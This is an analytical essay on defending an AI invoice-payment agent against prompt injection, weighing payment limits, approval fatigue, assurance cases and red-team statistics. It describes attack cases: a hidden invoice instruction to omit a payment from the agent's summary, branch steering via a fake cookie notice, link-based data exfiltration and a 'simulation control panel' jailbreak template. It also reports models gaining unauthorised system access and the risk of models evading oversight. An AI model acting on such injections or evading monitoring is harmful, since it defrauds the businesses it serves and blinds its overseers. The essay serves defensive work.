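Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any policies on the data, and adding policies can lower task completion much further. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built a related system that writes a complete plan first and then rejects it if untrusted data, such as an attacker's bank account in an invoice, would reach a sensitive action. With the data checks off, the system completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks, and four of 949 attacks succeeded. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded, but the system completed only 29% of tasks.

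That is a lot of lost tasks for stopping four attacks, although Girrens and Wang say their attack set only weakly tests the delayed attacks they care about most. They also used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. A stronger planner might recover some of the lost tasks, but probably not all, because the checks rejected about half of all runs. Many ordinary tasks, such as paying an invoice, consist of acting on outside information.

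Accounts payable has an advantage here because the company already holds trusted copies of the most sensitive values. The account number can come from the supplier record and the amount from the purchase order, so only the order number needs to come from the PDF. Girrens and Wang suggest that future systems could treat a value as more trustworthy once it has passed an explicit check, and comparing an invoice with its order would be such a check. A new bank account number is harder to check because it comes from outside and the company has nothing to compare it with, so somebody still has to phone the supplier.

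Agents that operate a graphical screen lose more performance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL for these agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. It is harder to write a policy for clicks than for a payment tool, because a click might log in, delete a file or approve a transfer, depending on what is on the screen. A manufacturer that wants firm limits would do better to connect its agent directly to the finance system than to have it work through the screen.

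### Capping the loss

A company can limit the damage without CaMeL. Willison advises giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief can't do much with stolen credentials. The finance system can enforce similar limits on payments, even when a request comes from the agent's own login. OpenAI, in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions an agent is authorized to take.

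In this invented example, an attacker takes complete control of the invoice agent and has one bank account to receive the money. The manufacturer has £600,000 in its own account and notices the takeover at the end of the second working day. Each row adds a limit to the ones above it.

| Limit in the finance system | Largest possible loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | £600,000 |
| £5,000 per payment | £600,000 |
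| £100,000 a day in total | £200,000 |
| £10,000 a day to any one bank account | £20,000 |
| Five working days before new bank details take effect | £0 |

The limit on each payment achieves nothing on its own, because the agent can make 120 payments of £5,000. The limit on the daily total helps, but the manufacturer can't set it very low. The company pays 24,000 small invoices a year, or 96 per working day, and if they average £800, legitimate payments come to £76,800 a day.

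The limit per bank account helps only if the attacker has few accounts. With *n* accounts and *d* days before anyone notices, the loss can reach *d* × min(£100,000, *n* × £10,000). An attacker with ten accounts can again take £200,000 in two days. The limit also has to apply to the receiving account rather than the supplier's name, or a hijacked agent could change ten suppliers' bank details to the same account and send it the full £100,000 a day.

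The delay helps the most because it lets a clerk cancel a change to Norbury's bank details before any money moves. But somebody has to notice the change in time, and they may not if no money is missing. The finance system could send an alert to the phone number or address Norbury registered earlier, which the agent must not be able to change. If nobody reads the alert and the company notices the change only two days after the new details take effect, the attacker with one account gets £20,000 and the attacker with ten gets £200,000.

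The figures in the table don't depend on how often attacks succeed, so they would stay the same even if a new kind of injection worked every time. The limits do cause some inconvenience. Suppliers that really have changed banks wait up to a week for their money, and a clerk has to get involved when a supplier has more than £10,000 of invoices due on one day.

The same approach works for other actions that the manufacturer can make reversible. Payments can wait in a queue until the evening, and the agent can mark a record as closed without deleting it. An email can't be taken back once it has left the company, so a limit on email has to restrict the recipients and the contents.

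### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker can also do harm without making the agent break a limit. Foerster and colleagues call one version of this branch steering. In their tests, a web page showed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. The agent took only actions that were in its plan, but it chose them based on false information.

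The invoice agent has similar weaknesses. If a rule allows it to email any supplier on file, a hijacked agent could send Norbury's prices to a competing packaging firm that also supplies the company. Ma and Schmid (2026) acknowledge in *SecureClaw* that their own system can fail this way, when a policy is too coarse to block an action on the wrong person or object. SecureClaw ties each approval to one exact request, so changing the recipient afterwards cancels the approval. On AgentDojo, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.48% for an unprotected agent to 0.64%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 70% to about 61%.

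Limits can also have flaws. Anthropic once allowed Claude's web-fetching tool to open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. Willison describes how a researcher, Ayush Paul, exploited the permission to open links on fetched pages. Paul built a site with one link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by clicking through them. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. Salesforce restricted which sites its agent's replies could load images from, but its approved list included an expired domain. Security researchers bought the domain and received customers' data.

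Limits on what an agent can do also need testing, so it goes too far to claim that they make the agent safe "whatever the tests show." But these tests resemble ordinary penetration tests, so engineers can confirm that a repaired rule blocks the same attack every time.

People who favour limits can accept that permitted actions will sometimes cause harm. They aim to choose permissions whose worst use the company could survive. This is easier with money than with information, because a company can set a maximum payment but can't easily say how much of its price list could leak without serious harm.

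### When people approve everything

Under the Rule of Two, an agent often has to ask a person for approval, and the best evidence on how people handle such requests is discouraging. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are presumably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

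Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

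Anthropic sells the automated check. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own work. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

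If the experiment's results hold even roughly for payments, they change the earlier calculation for invoices of £5,000 or less. That calculation assumed that the clerk catches every fraud, which put the break-even point at a 3.2% attack success rate. If the clerk catches only 13.6% of frauds, the break-even point rises to 23.5%, and if the clerk catches 5%, it rises to 64%. A clerk who approves 96 small invoices a day would be well past the fiftieth prompt by the end of the first day.

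The check is easier to justify for changes to bank details. The company makes only about 150 a year, and each fraudulent one could cost £36,800. Even if the check caught only 13.6% of frauds, it would pay for itself once about one attack in 1,000 succeeded. A phone call to a number already on file should catch more, because it gives the clerk information that the agent didn't supply. Anthropic's data also suggest that people look harder at some kinds of request, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests.

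Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of a commissioned test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. He describes a possible attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files with a particular tool before running the tests, but the tool actually steals data. The instruction looks like normal setup work, so he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it. He would rather find a way to run agents without the data or tools that could do harm.

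### Withholding irreversible actions

The strict form of this view bars agents from taking any irreversible action. Under a rule that David C repeats from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Norbury's staff can send the manufacturer an invoice but can't release the payment, so an agent that has just read Norbury's email shouldn't be able to release it either.

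Under this rule, the invoice agent could read mail, match invoices to orders, draft payments and ask the clerk questions. It would have no payment tool and no way to change bank details or write to outsiders. The clerk would release payments from the finance system, using the account numbers held there. A hijacked agent could waste the clerk's time or prepare a misleading draft, but it couldn't send money. The six security agencies similarly advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks.

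The manufacturer would keep much of the agent's value, since matching documents probably takes longer than releasing a payment. At two minutes each, releasing payment for all 27,000 invoices of up to £20,000 would cost £18,000 a year in clerk time. The clerk could save most of that by releasing each day's payments as one batch, but would then approve about 108 payments with one click. The finance system's checks on the account and the order would be almost the only safeguard on the small ones.

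Supporters of bounded autonomy would question the need for the clerk when code has already confirmed that the goods arrived, the amount matches the order and the money is going to an account on file. They have a good case for those payments. The strict rule is much easier to defend for new bank details and emails to outsiders, where the company has no trusted record to check against and may be unable to undo a mistake.

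## The case for treating red-teaming as one part of a larger argument

Whether a clerk should keep approving the agent's small payments depends on how well the agent resists attackers, but also on whether the finance system enforces its limits, whether the agent pays the right amount on ordinary days, and how quickly somebody notices when it doesn't. A red-team report covers little beyond the first of these, so some people would have the manufacturer base its decision on a full assurance case.

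The practice comes from engineering. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs write safety cases, which are assurance cases about physical danger. AI researchers have since adapted the idea. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a report of this kind for Anthropic as practice for a commitment in the company's safety policy. Once its models pass a certain capability threshold, Anthropic has to identify the risks of misaligned models and explain how it has reduced them.

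*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) treats a business agent's good test score as "one input to the release decision". Approval would also require evidence about the agent's instructions and data, its legal compliance, and the company's ability to monitor and stop it. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which shares its name with the tool the paper proposes.

Governments have moved in a similar direction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published joint guidance on adopting agents on 1 May 2026, according to the US cyber-security agency CISA (2026). They don't describe a formal assurance case, but they recommend red-teaming as one practice among many, alongside isolation, logging, monitoring and human approval. They also doubt the tests, because small changes in wording can alter the results and test conditions only partly match real deployments.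 They think these problems can make reliable validation "nearly impossible", and they advise organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

### The parts of a case

An assurance case starts with a claim specific enough to disprove. "The agent is secure" is too vague. The writer divides the claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. The case also lists its assumptions, which are statements it relies on without proving, such as "the attacker can't log in to the finance system".

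Safety engineers call a doubt that could break one of these links a defeater. Suppose testers send the invoice agent 500 malicious PDFs, none works, and the manufacturer concludes that outsiders can't redirect a payment by email. A critic could disprove that conclusion by producing a PDF that does work, or show that the test result is wrong, perhaps because the checking program was reading an old copy of the supplier records. The critic could also accept the result but point out that all 500 PDFs were in English, while a third of the suppliers write in German. This language gap is the easiest problem to miss because everything in the test report is true.

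### A case for the invoice agent

The manufacturer might claim that letting the agent pay invoices of up to £5,000 without approval will cost less in wrong payments than the £16,000 a year it saves in clerk time. The manufacturer would be assuming that payments can go only to accounts already on file and that a clerk still approves changes to bank details.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | A possible defeater | What red-teaming contributes |
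| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 0.2% of attacks by email succeed | Adaptive attacks on the agent as deployed | Real criminals are more skilled than the testers | Most of the support |
| A hijacked agent can't pay any one account more than £10,000 a day | Direct tests of the finance system | Another tool or login can raise the limit | Some, if the testers may attack the finance system too |
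| Without an attacker, the agent makes at most one wrong payment in 2,000 | Reliability tests on real invoices | New suppliers use formats missing from the sample | Almost nothing |
| Somebody notices a wrong payment and stops the agent within two working days | Drills with planted errors | The clerk relies on a summary the agent wrote | A little, if nobody warns the clerk about the test |
| The company is still running the agent it tested | Version records for the model, instructions and tools | The model's developer changes it without notice | Nothing |

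Red-teaming may turn up an ordinary error by accident. In five of the 20 attempts in the invented test described earlier, attackers got the agent to pay an invoice twice. But the manufacturer can't learn from that result how often the agent pays twice when nobody is trying to make it.

Some invented figures show how much the larger argument depends on the other sub-claims. Suppose again that 100 attacks arrive in a year and that 0.18% succeed, the rate Anthropic measured for Opus 5 in coding with its probes on. Suppose also, pessimistically, that each successful attacker already has an account on file and takes £10,000 a day for two days. The expected loss to attackers is 100 × 0.0018 × £20,000, or £3,600 a year.

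The agent also pays 24,000 small invoices a year, averaging £800. At a rate of one wrong payment in 2,000, it makes 12 a year, worth £9,600. If the company recovers half of that, it loses £4,800. The total is £8,400, well below £16,000.

The total rises to £22,800 if the agent makes a wrong payment once in 500 invoices, or if nobody notices a hijacking for ten working days. Either change makes the claim false without changing the red-team result. The attack success rate matters too, since raising it to 0.56% would bring the total to exactly £16,000. But even if the manufacturer spent its whole testing budget on red-teaming, it could still be wrong about whether the agent saves money.

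Uncertainty also builds up across the sub-claims. If the manufacturer is 90% sure of each of the five, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 59% sure that all five are true. If the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The manufacturer might still benefit overall if one sub-claim is false, but it shouldn't assume that the whole case is fairly strong because each sub-claim is.

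Averaging the scores for each part of the case can hide a weak part. Bousetouane's index combines four scores with a geometric mean, which penalises one low score more than an ordinary average does. If an agent scored 95 for tested behaviour, 90 for its instructions and data, 80 for compliance and 20 for governance, the ordinary average would be 71 and the geometric mean 61. Even a geometric mean can hide a serious defect, so Bousetouane adds hard blocks. A critical safety failure or missing mandatory evidence keeps the final score below the level needed for release, whatever the other scores are.

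The hard blocks are more useful to the manufacturer than the score. If the company has never practised stopping the agent, it has no evidence for the fourth sub-claim, and a good red-team result can't supply it. The evidence for the index itself is limited, because Bousetouane tested whether the index could predict failures on new traps from the same testing tool, not losses in a real finance department.

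### Releasing the agent in stages

The manufacturer can't collect all this evidence before the agent starts work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to widen an agent's autonomy gradually and reduce it again after failures. They don't specify the stages or the evidence required for each, so the stages and requirements below are invented.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on | Events that send it back |
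| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow mode | Propose actions, which the harness records but doesn't carry out | At most three wrong payments in 6,000 small invoices; fewer than 0.2% of adaptive attacks succeed on a test copy | No earlier stage; after a failure, engineers fix the agent and restart the count |
| Approved actions | Pay after a clerk approves | The clerk catches nine in ten planted errors; staff can stop the agent within an hour | A tool call missing from the log; a bank-detail change nobody requested |
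| Unattended up to £500 | Pay small invoices within the daily limits | Three months in which supplier statements reveal no error that the company's own checks missed | Any successful attack; an error that took over two working days to find; a new model or tool |
| Unattended up to £5,000 | Pay within the same daily limits | Regular review to keep this authority | The same events |

In shadow mode, the agent reads real invoices while clerks continue to make the payments. When the agent calls the payment tool, the harness records the call and returns a simulated confirmation. The harness also has to show the invoice as paid if the agent later checks the finance system. Otherwise the agent may try to pay it again, which would look like an error but wouldn't happen in live use.

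Staff then compare the agent's proposed payments with the clerks' real ones. They have to investigate every disagreement, because the clerk may have made the mistake. Qi and colleagues recommend judging the process as well as the outcome before release. An agent that proposes the right payment without looking up the purchase order was right by luck and may get the next invoice wrong. Shadow mode can't show how suppliers would react to the agent's payments, though, because those payments are only proposed.

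The red-team test comes before the approval stage because approval may offer little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. A month of approved payments therefore proves little unless the company knows that the clerk is paying attention, which it can check by planting errors. Three wrong payments in 6,000 would match the target rate, but a sample that small leaves the true rate uncertain.

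A company can easily skip the right-hand column once the agent is working. In the agencies' example of a procurement agent, the organisation checked permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and other agents gradually came to rely on the procurement agent's output. The agencies recommend automatic rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected, and a way to return to an earlier version that worked. They also want the people who design or operate the system, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

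### What operating experience adds

Three months of unattended payments would give the manufacturer about 6,000 real invoices, including odd formats and supplier mistakes that no tester thought of. Processing them would provide good evidence about ordinary errors and test the staff and the finance system as well as the model.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

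Operating experience is much weaker evidence about attackers. If 100 attacks arrive in a year, the manufacturer should expect about 25 in three months. Even if each had a 3.2% chance of success, the break-even rate calculated earlier, the manufacturer would have a 44% chance of seeing no successful attack in that time. A clean record is even weaker evidence if criminals haven't yet discovered that the manufacturer uses an agent.

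The company may also fail to notice a successful attack. An unpaid supplier will complain within days, but one who is paid twice has less reason to call. A hijacked agent may leave the payment out of its summary, as the hidden sentence in the Norbury invoice instructed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend that independent monitoring systems check the agent's reports against system logs that agents can't write to. The manufacturer could also compare its payments with suppliers' statements every month.

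Even a company with Anthropic's resources can find incidents late. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A configuration error in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether Anthropic could confirm that these were the only incidents, and exactly what its review of 141,006 test runs had covered. By 9 September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

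A clean record is therefore only as reliable as the manufacturer's ability to detect failures. The manufacturer can measure that ability by planting errors and counting how many its staff find. If they find half, the number of real errors may be about twice the number on record, provided planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

### An assurance case in use

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is structured much like an assurance case, although it concerns far larger dangers than a wrong payment. In the part on misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, Anthropic's main claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. Anthropic identifies eight ways the harm could happen, such as a model sabotaging safety research or running outside the company's control, and makes eight supporting claims.

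Anthropic makes separate arguments about different kinds of misalignment. It has already seen some misaligned behaviour in its models, but considers the expected harm low. It thinks severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely, because its tests would probably have revealed it. It is less sure about severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations, which tests could more easily miss.

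Much of this argument depends on Anthropic's first supporting claim, that its models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight without leaving evidence. If a model could hide its behaviour well, the lack of evidence in the tests would mean much less, and several other claims would also weaken. Because the argument's structure makes this dependence visible, critics can focus on the first claim.

Anthropic also argues that it would probably stop a misaligned model before a catastrophe, because the model would likely try more than once, monitoring would cover some of the attempts and catch at least one, and staff would act in time. This argument is weaker for the manufacturer's invoice agent, because a thief can succeed with a single £5,000 payment and the manufacturer can't count on a second attempt. The manufacturer could argue that monitoring would cut short a long series of thefts, but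 not that it would prevent the first.

In a later system card, Anthropic explains that it raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in cyber-security tests had made the company less certain. It published the August report before reviewing the transcripts of another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests.

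A different part of the report includes an example of a false assumption. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes filters that should have stopped Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but didn't run on contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it revised a past risk rating for the worse after disclosing it. Red-teaming the filters would not have exposed the problem if the testers' traffic went through them. The manufacturer could guard against a similar gap by sending a harmless test injection through its live inbox every week and checking that the safeguard flags it.

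### Wanted conclusions, cost and age

An assurance case can look thorough and still be wrong, especially when its writers want a particular answer. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft missed the danger of a fuel fire, and in 2006 one of the aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Someone at the manufacturer who has already promised the board £16,000 in savings may likewise assume the agent is safe when writing its assurance case.

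Defenders of assurance cases reply that a written argument at least gives others something specific to criticize. METR could accept Anthropic's overall conclusion on sabotage while naming the sub-claims it found weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers another part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The manufacturer could ask an internal auditor with no stake in the project to do similar work.

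That reply is only partly convincing because the reviewer still depends on the developer for much of the evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of these reports but now values them for disclosing alarming facts that Anthropic could have kept to itself. But that judgement assumes that Anthropic hasn't left out the worst. The invoice agent's auditor should therefore be able to search the finance system directly, without relying on evidence from the project team.

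Cost is also a problem. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the August report is 186 pages long and that a new edition appears every three to six months. A manufacturer trying to save £16,000 a year can't afford anything similar. Eighty hours of staff time at £60 an hour would cost £4,800, and the company would save nothing during three months of shadow mode.

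The usual answer is to match the effort to the possible loss. An agent that only reads invoices might need only a single page. For the payment agent, the five-row table and its supporting records may be enough. A software vendor could also supply part of the evidence to all its customers, though each customer would still have to test its own finance system and staff. If even a short case costs more than the agent saves, the manufacturer can let the clerk keep control of the payment tool.

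Assurance cases also go out of date quickly. Anthropic (2025) based its first report on evidence gathered mostly up to 20 August 2025 and published it ten weeks later. The August 2026 report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 5, which the report didn't cover. Tests can become less useful too. rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning that models score so highly that the company can no longer learn much from the results about how capable a new model is.

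The manufacturer can reduce this problem by recording which changes invalidate which evidence. A new model would require new red-team and reliability tests, but the tests of the finance system's limits would still count. A new payment tool would require new tests of the limits as well. This works only if somebody tells the person responsible for the case about each change. Until the new results arrive, a clerk should go back to approving the agent's payments.

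## What a low attack success rate proves statistically

The manufacturer's assurance case starts with the claim that fewer than 0.2% of attacks by email succeed. If testers attack the agent and every attempt fails, how strongly this supports the claim depends on how many attacks they tried and how much the attacks differed from one another.

### The limit after a clean test

If attacks are independent trials with a true success rate of *q*, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. An agent that falls for 10% of attacks would resist 20 in a row about 12% of the time, so 20 failed attacks can't rule out a 10% success rate. By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest rate not ruled out at 95% confidence. With more than about 30 trials, this is close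 to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true attack success rate were above the limit, a test with no successful attacks would happen less than one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

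| Independent trials, all clean | Highest rate still open | Where the number comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 129 | 2.3% | Scenarios in Anthropic's browser test |
| 500 | 0.60% | The malicious PDFs in the assurance-case example |
| 1,290 | 0.23% | Attempts in the browser test |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | Needed for the manufacturer's claim |
| 22,200 | 1 in 7,400 | Needed before the agent changes bank details alone |
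| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Needed for a very low rate |

The browser test appears twice because its results can be counted by scenario or by attempt. With auto mode on, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. If we count by scenario, an attacker with ten tries might still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. The success rate per attempt can't be higher than the rate per scenario, so 2.3% is a safe upper limit for both. Counting by attempt gives an upper limit of 0.23% for the rate per attempt, but only if the ten attempts at each scenario were independent.

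A slightly longer calculation covers tests in which a few attacks succeed. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 worked in one of 14 scenarios. Because the sample is so small, the true share of scenarios in which attacks work could be as high as about 30%.

### Successes come in clusters

The coding test shows that attempts aren't independent. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 without safeguards, and 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, we would expect at least one success in 67% of scenarios (1 − 0.9944^200), or about 27 of the 40. Attacks succeeded in only 13, and luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

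The same calculation for other tests, all without safeguards, gives similar gaps.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Scenarios with a success, if attempts were independent | Actual number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan competition | 0.5% | 30 of 37 | 13 |

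The last row is less exact because participants chose which scenarios to attack. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 320 per scenario. If those attempts were spread unevenly, the expected number would be below 30, though probably not as low as 13.

Some scenarios are easier to attack, and some attacks are much better than others. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. An average success rate of 0.5% can therefore come from many attacks that almost never work and a few that work about half the time.

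Attacks by the same person also have a lot in common. Dziemian and colleagues found that one participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models, that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Of the five templates that worked widely, this one and three others each came from a single participant. If a company hires three testers and gets 1,500 attempts, it may have tested its agent against only three people's ideas.

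Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, because ten people from one street give less information than ten people from ten streets. They divide the number of interviews by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people in each group and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike their answers are. *ρ* is 0 if answers within a group are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if they are always the same. The result is the effective sample size, the number of independent interviews that would give the same amount of information.

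For the browser test, *m* is 10. The clean run had no successes, so *ρ* has to be estimated from the run without safeguards. All of that run's roughly 48 successes came from eleven scenarios, which puts *ρ* at about 0.4 if those scenarios were about equally easy to attack. The 1,290 attempts then count as about 280 independent ones, and the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 1.1%. This figure is rough because auto mode may change which attacks cluster together.

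More attempts at the same scenarios would hardly improve it. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of scenarios divided by *ρ*, which is about 320 here. Clustering can be a problem even when *ρ* is tiny. With 200 attempts per scenario, as in the coding test, a *ρ* of 0.01 reduces 8,000 attempts to the equivalent of about 2,700 independent ones.

The manufacturer needs 1,500 independent clean trials to support its 0.2% figure. With ten attempts per scenario and a *ρ* of 0.4, it needs 6,900 attempts across 690 scenarios, over five times as many scenarios as Anthropic used. It would do better to write more scenarios, try each one fewer times and hire testers who don't share techniques with each other.

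### From a rate to a year of email

The earlier cost calculation used a guess of 100 attacks a year. For other numbers, the chance that at least one of *N* independent hostile messages works is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, where *q* is the chance that a single message works. The columns below use 0.2% and the two higher limits from the browser test as values of *q*. The 0.2% figure is both the manufacturer's target and the rate Anthropic measured for a single attempt against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

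| Hostile messages in a year | *q* = 0.2% | *q* = 1.1% | *q* = 2.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 18% | 67% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |

Only hostile messages count towards *N*. A manufacturer that receives 27,000 invoices a year is in the first row if ten of them carry an attack. At an attack success rate of 0.2%, 25 hostile messages in a year would give it about a 5% chance of a successful attack.

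Whether that is tolerable depends on how much a successful attack costs. In the earlier example, having a clerk approve small payments costs £16,000 a year, and each successful attack takes £5,000. At a 0.2% success rate, each hostile message costs the company £10 on average, so even a clerk who catches every attack is worth the expense only if at least 1,600 hostile messages arrive a year. Checking changes to bank details costs £500 a year, and a successful attack there costs £36,800. Each hostile message then costs about £74 on average, so seven a year are enough to justify the check.

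A low attack success rate means something different for a vendor than for any one customer. If 5,000 companies run the same agent and each receives 100 hostile messages a year, a 0.2% success rate would result in about 1,000 successful attacks. Most of those companies would see none that year and might reasonably be satisfied with the product.

Clustering also affects the exposure calculation. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) compares two cases for harmful requests to a language model. In the first, each attempt uses a new, randomly chosen request, and the formula above holds with the average success rate. In the second, an attacker keeps trying the same request. Because some requests are much harder than others, the chance of success then rises more slowly, roughly as 1 − *C* × *N*^(−*α*), where *C* and *α* describe how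 much the difficulty varies.

Fitting that model to the two coding figures, success in 0.56% of attempts and in 13 of 40 scenarios, gives an *α* of about 0.2. The fitted model predicts that 1,000 attempts per scenario would succeed in about 20 of the 40, while the independent formula predicts success in nearly all. So a determined attacker limited to one scenario may do worse than the average rate suggests.

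The losses are more uneven, though. Suppose one email design in 250 works half the time and the rest never work, so the average success rate is still 0.2%. A criminal who picks a design at random and sends 1,000 copies has a 0.4% chance of success instead of 86%. But if the chosen design is the one that works, about 500 copies succeed. The expected number of successes is two in both cases, but whether the company survives 500 successes depends on its daily payment limit.

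### One in a million

Some companies will want an agent that fails far less often than once in 500 attacks, perhaps because one failure could expose every customer's records. To show by testing alone that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds, they would need to run about three million independent attacks and see them all fail.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* described this problem in aviation in 1993. It considers a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Observing one failure would therefore take an average of more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

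Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. They set this exception aside because flight computers handle ten or more inputs every second. But an invoice agent handles about a hundred a day, and a company can run many copies at once, so three million runs would be expensive but not unreasonable.

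Repeating the same scenarios adds little information. Three million attempts at Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios would count as only about 320 independent ones if *ρ*, the correlation between attempts at the same scenario, is 0.4. Somebody would have to write an enormous number of new scenarios, and if a program wrote them, any patterns it repeated would be another source of clustering.

Errors in judging also matter more at this scale. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies the exposure formula to false reports of success by the automated judge. With one false report per 10,000 attempts, three million attempts would produce about 300 for people to check. Missed successes are worse because nobody checks them. If the judge misses half of all real successes, the true limit after a clean test is twice the calculated one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high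 dependability…*, note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt is now about whether the test software and its judgements of which results are correct can be trusted.

A company might try to avoid the three million trials by multiplying the miss rates of the probe and the classifier. If 3,000 trials of each without a miss put its miss rate below one in 1,000, fewer than one attack in a million would get past both, provided they fail independently. But the company would need evidence of that independence, and measuring directly how often both fail together would again take three million trials.

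Butler and Finelli make this argument about aircraft that run several separately written programs and let them vote. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a reason to expect programs to fail on the same inputs even when different teams wrote them with no contact. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult and the other program is more likely to fail too. Experiments they cite found that a second version did improve reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions failed independently.

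### What prior knowledge adds

Littlewood and Strigini ask how much earlier knowledge could make up for a short test. They use Bayesian statistics, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with each result. An observer who starts with no particular belief and sees 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. By the same reasoning, an observer who sees 1,290 independent attacks fail should give only even odds that the next 1,290 will all fail too.

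They then ask what an observer must already believe to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of reaching a million. In their examples, the observer must give that outcome a probability of 46% to 50% before the test begins, so the test adds almost nothing to the observer's confidence.

So the prior belief needs a good basis of its own. A record with similar products can provide one, but it builds slowly. If four earlier products from the same process had all met their target, and the company knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the fifth a five-in-six chance of meeting its target. They also point out that nobody has a reliable measure of how similar two pieces of software are. This is a serious problem with language models, as Opus 5.5's greater weakness to pasted instructions shows.

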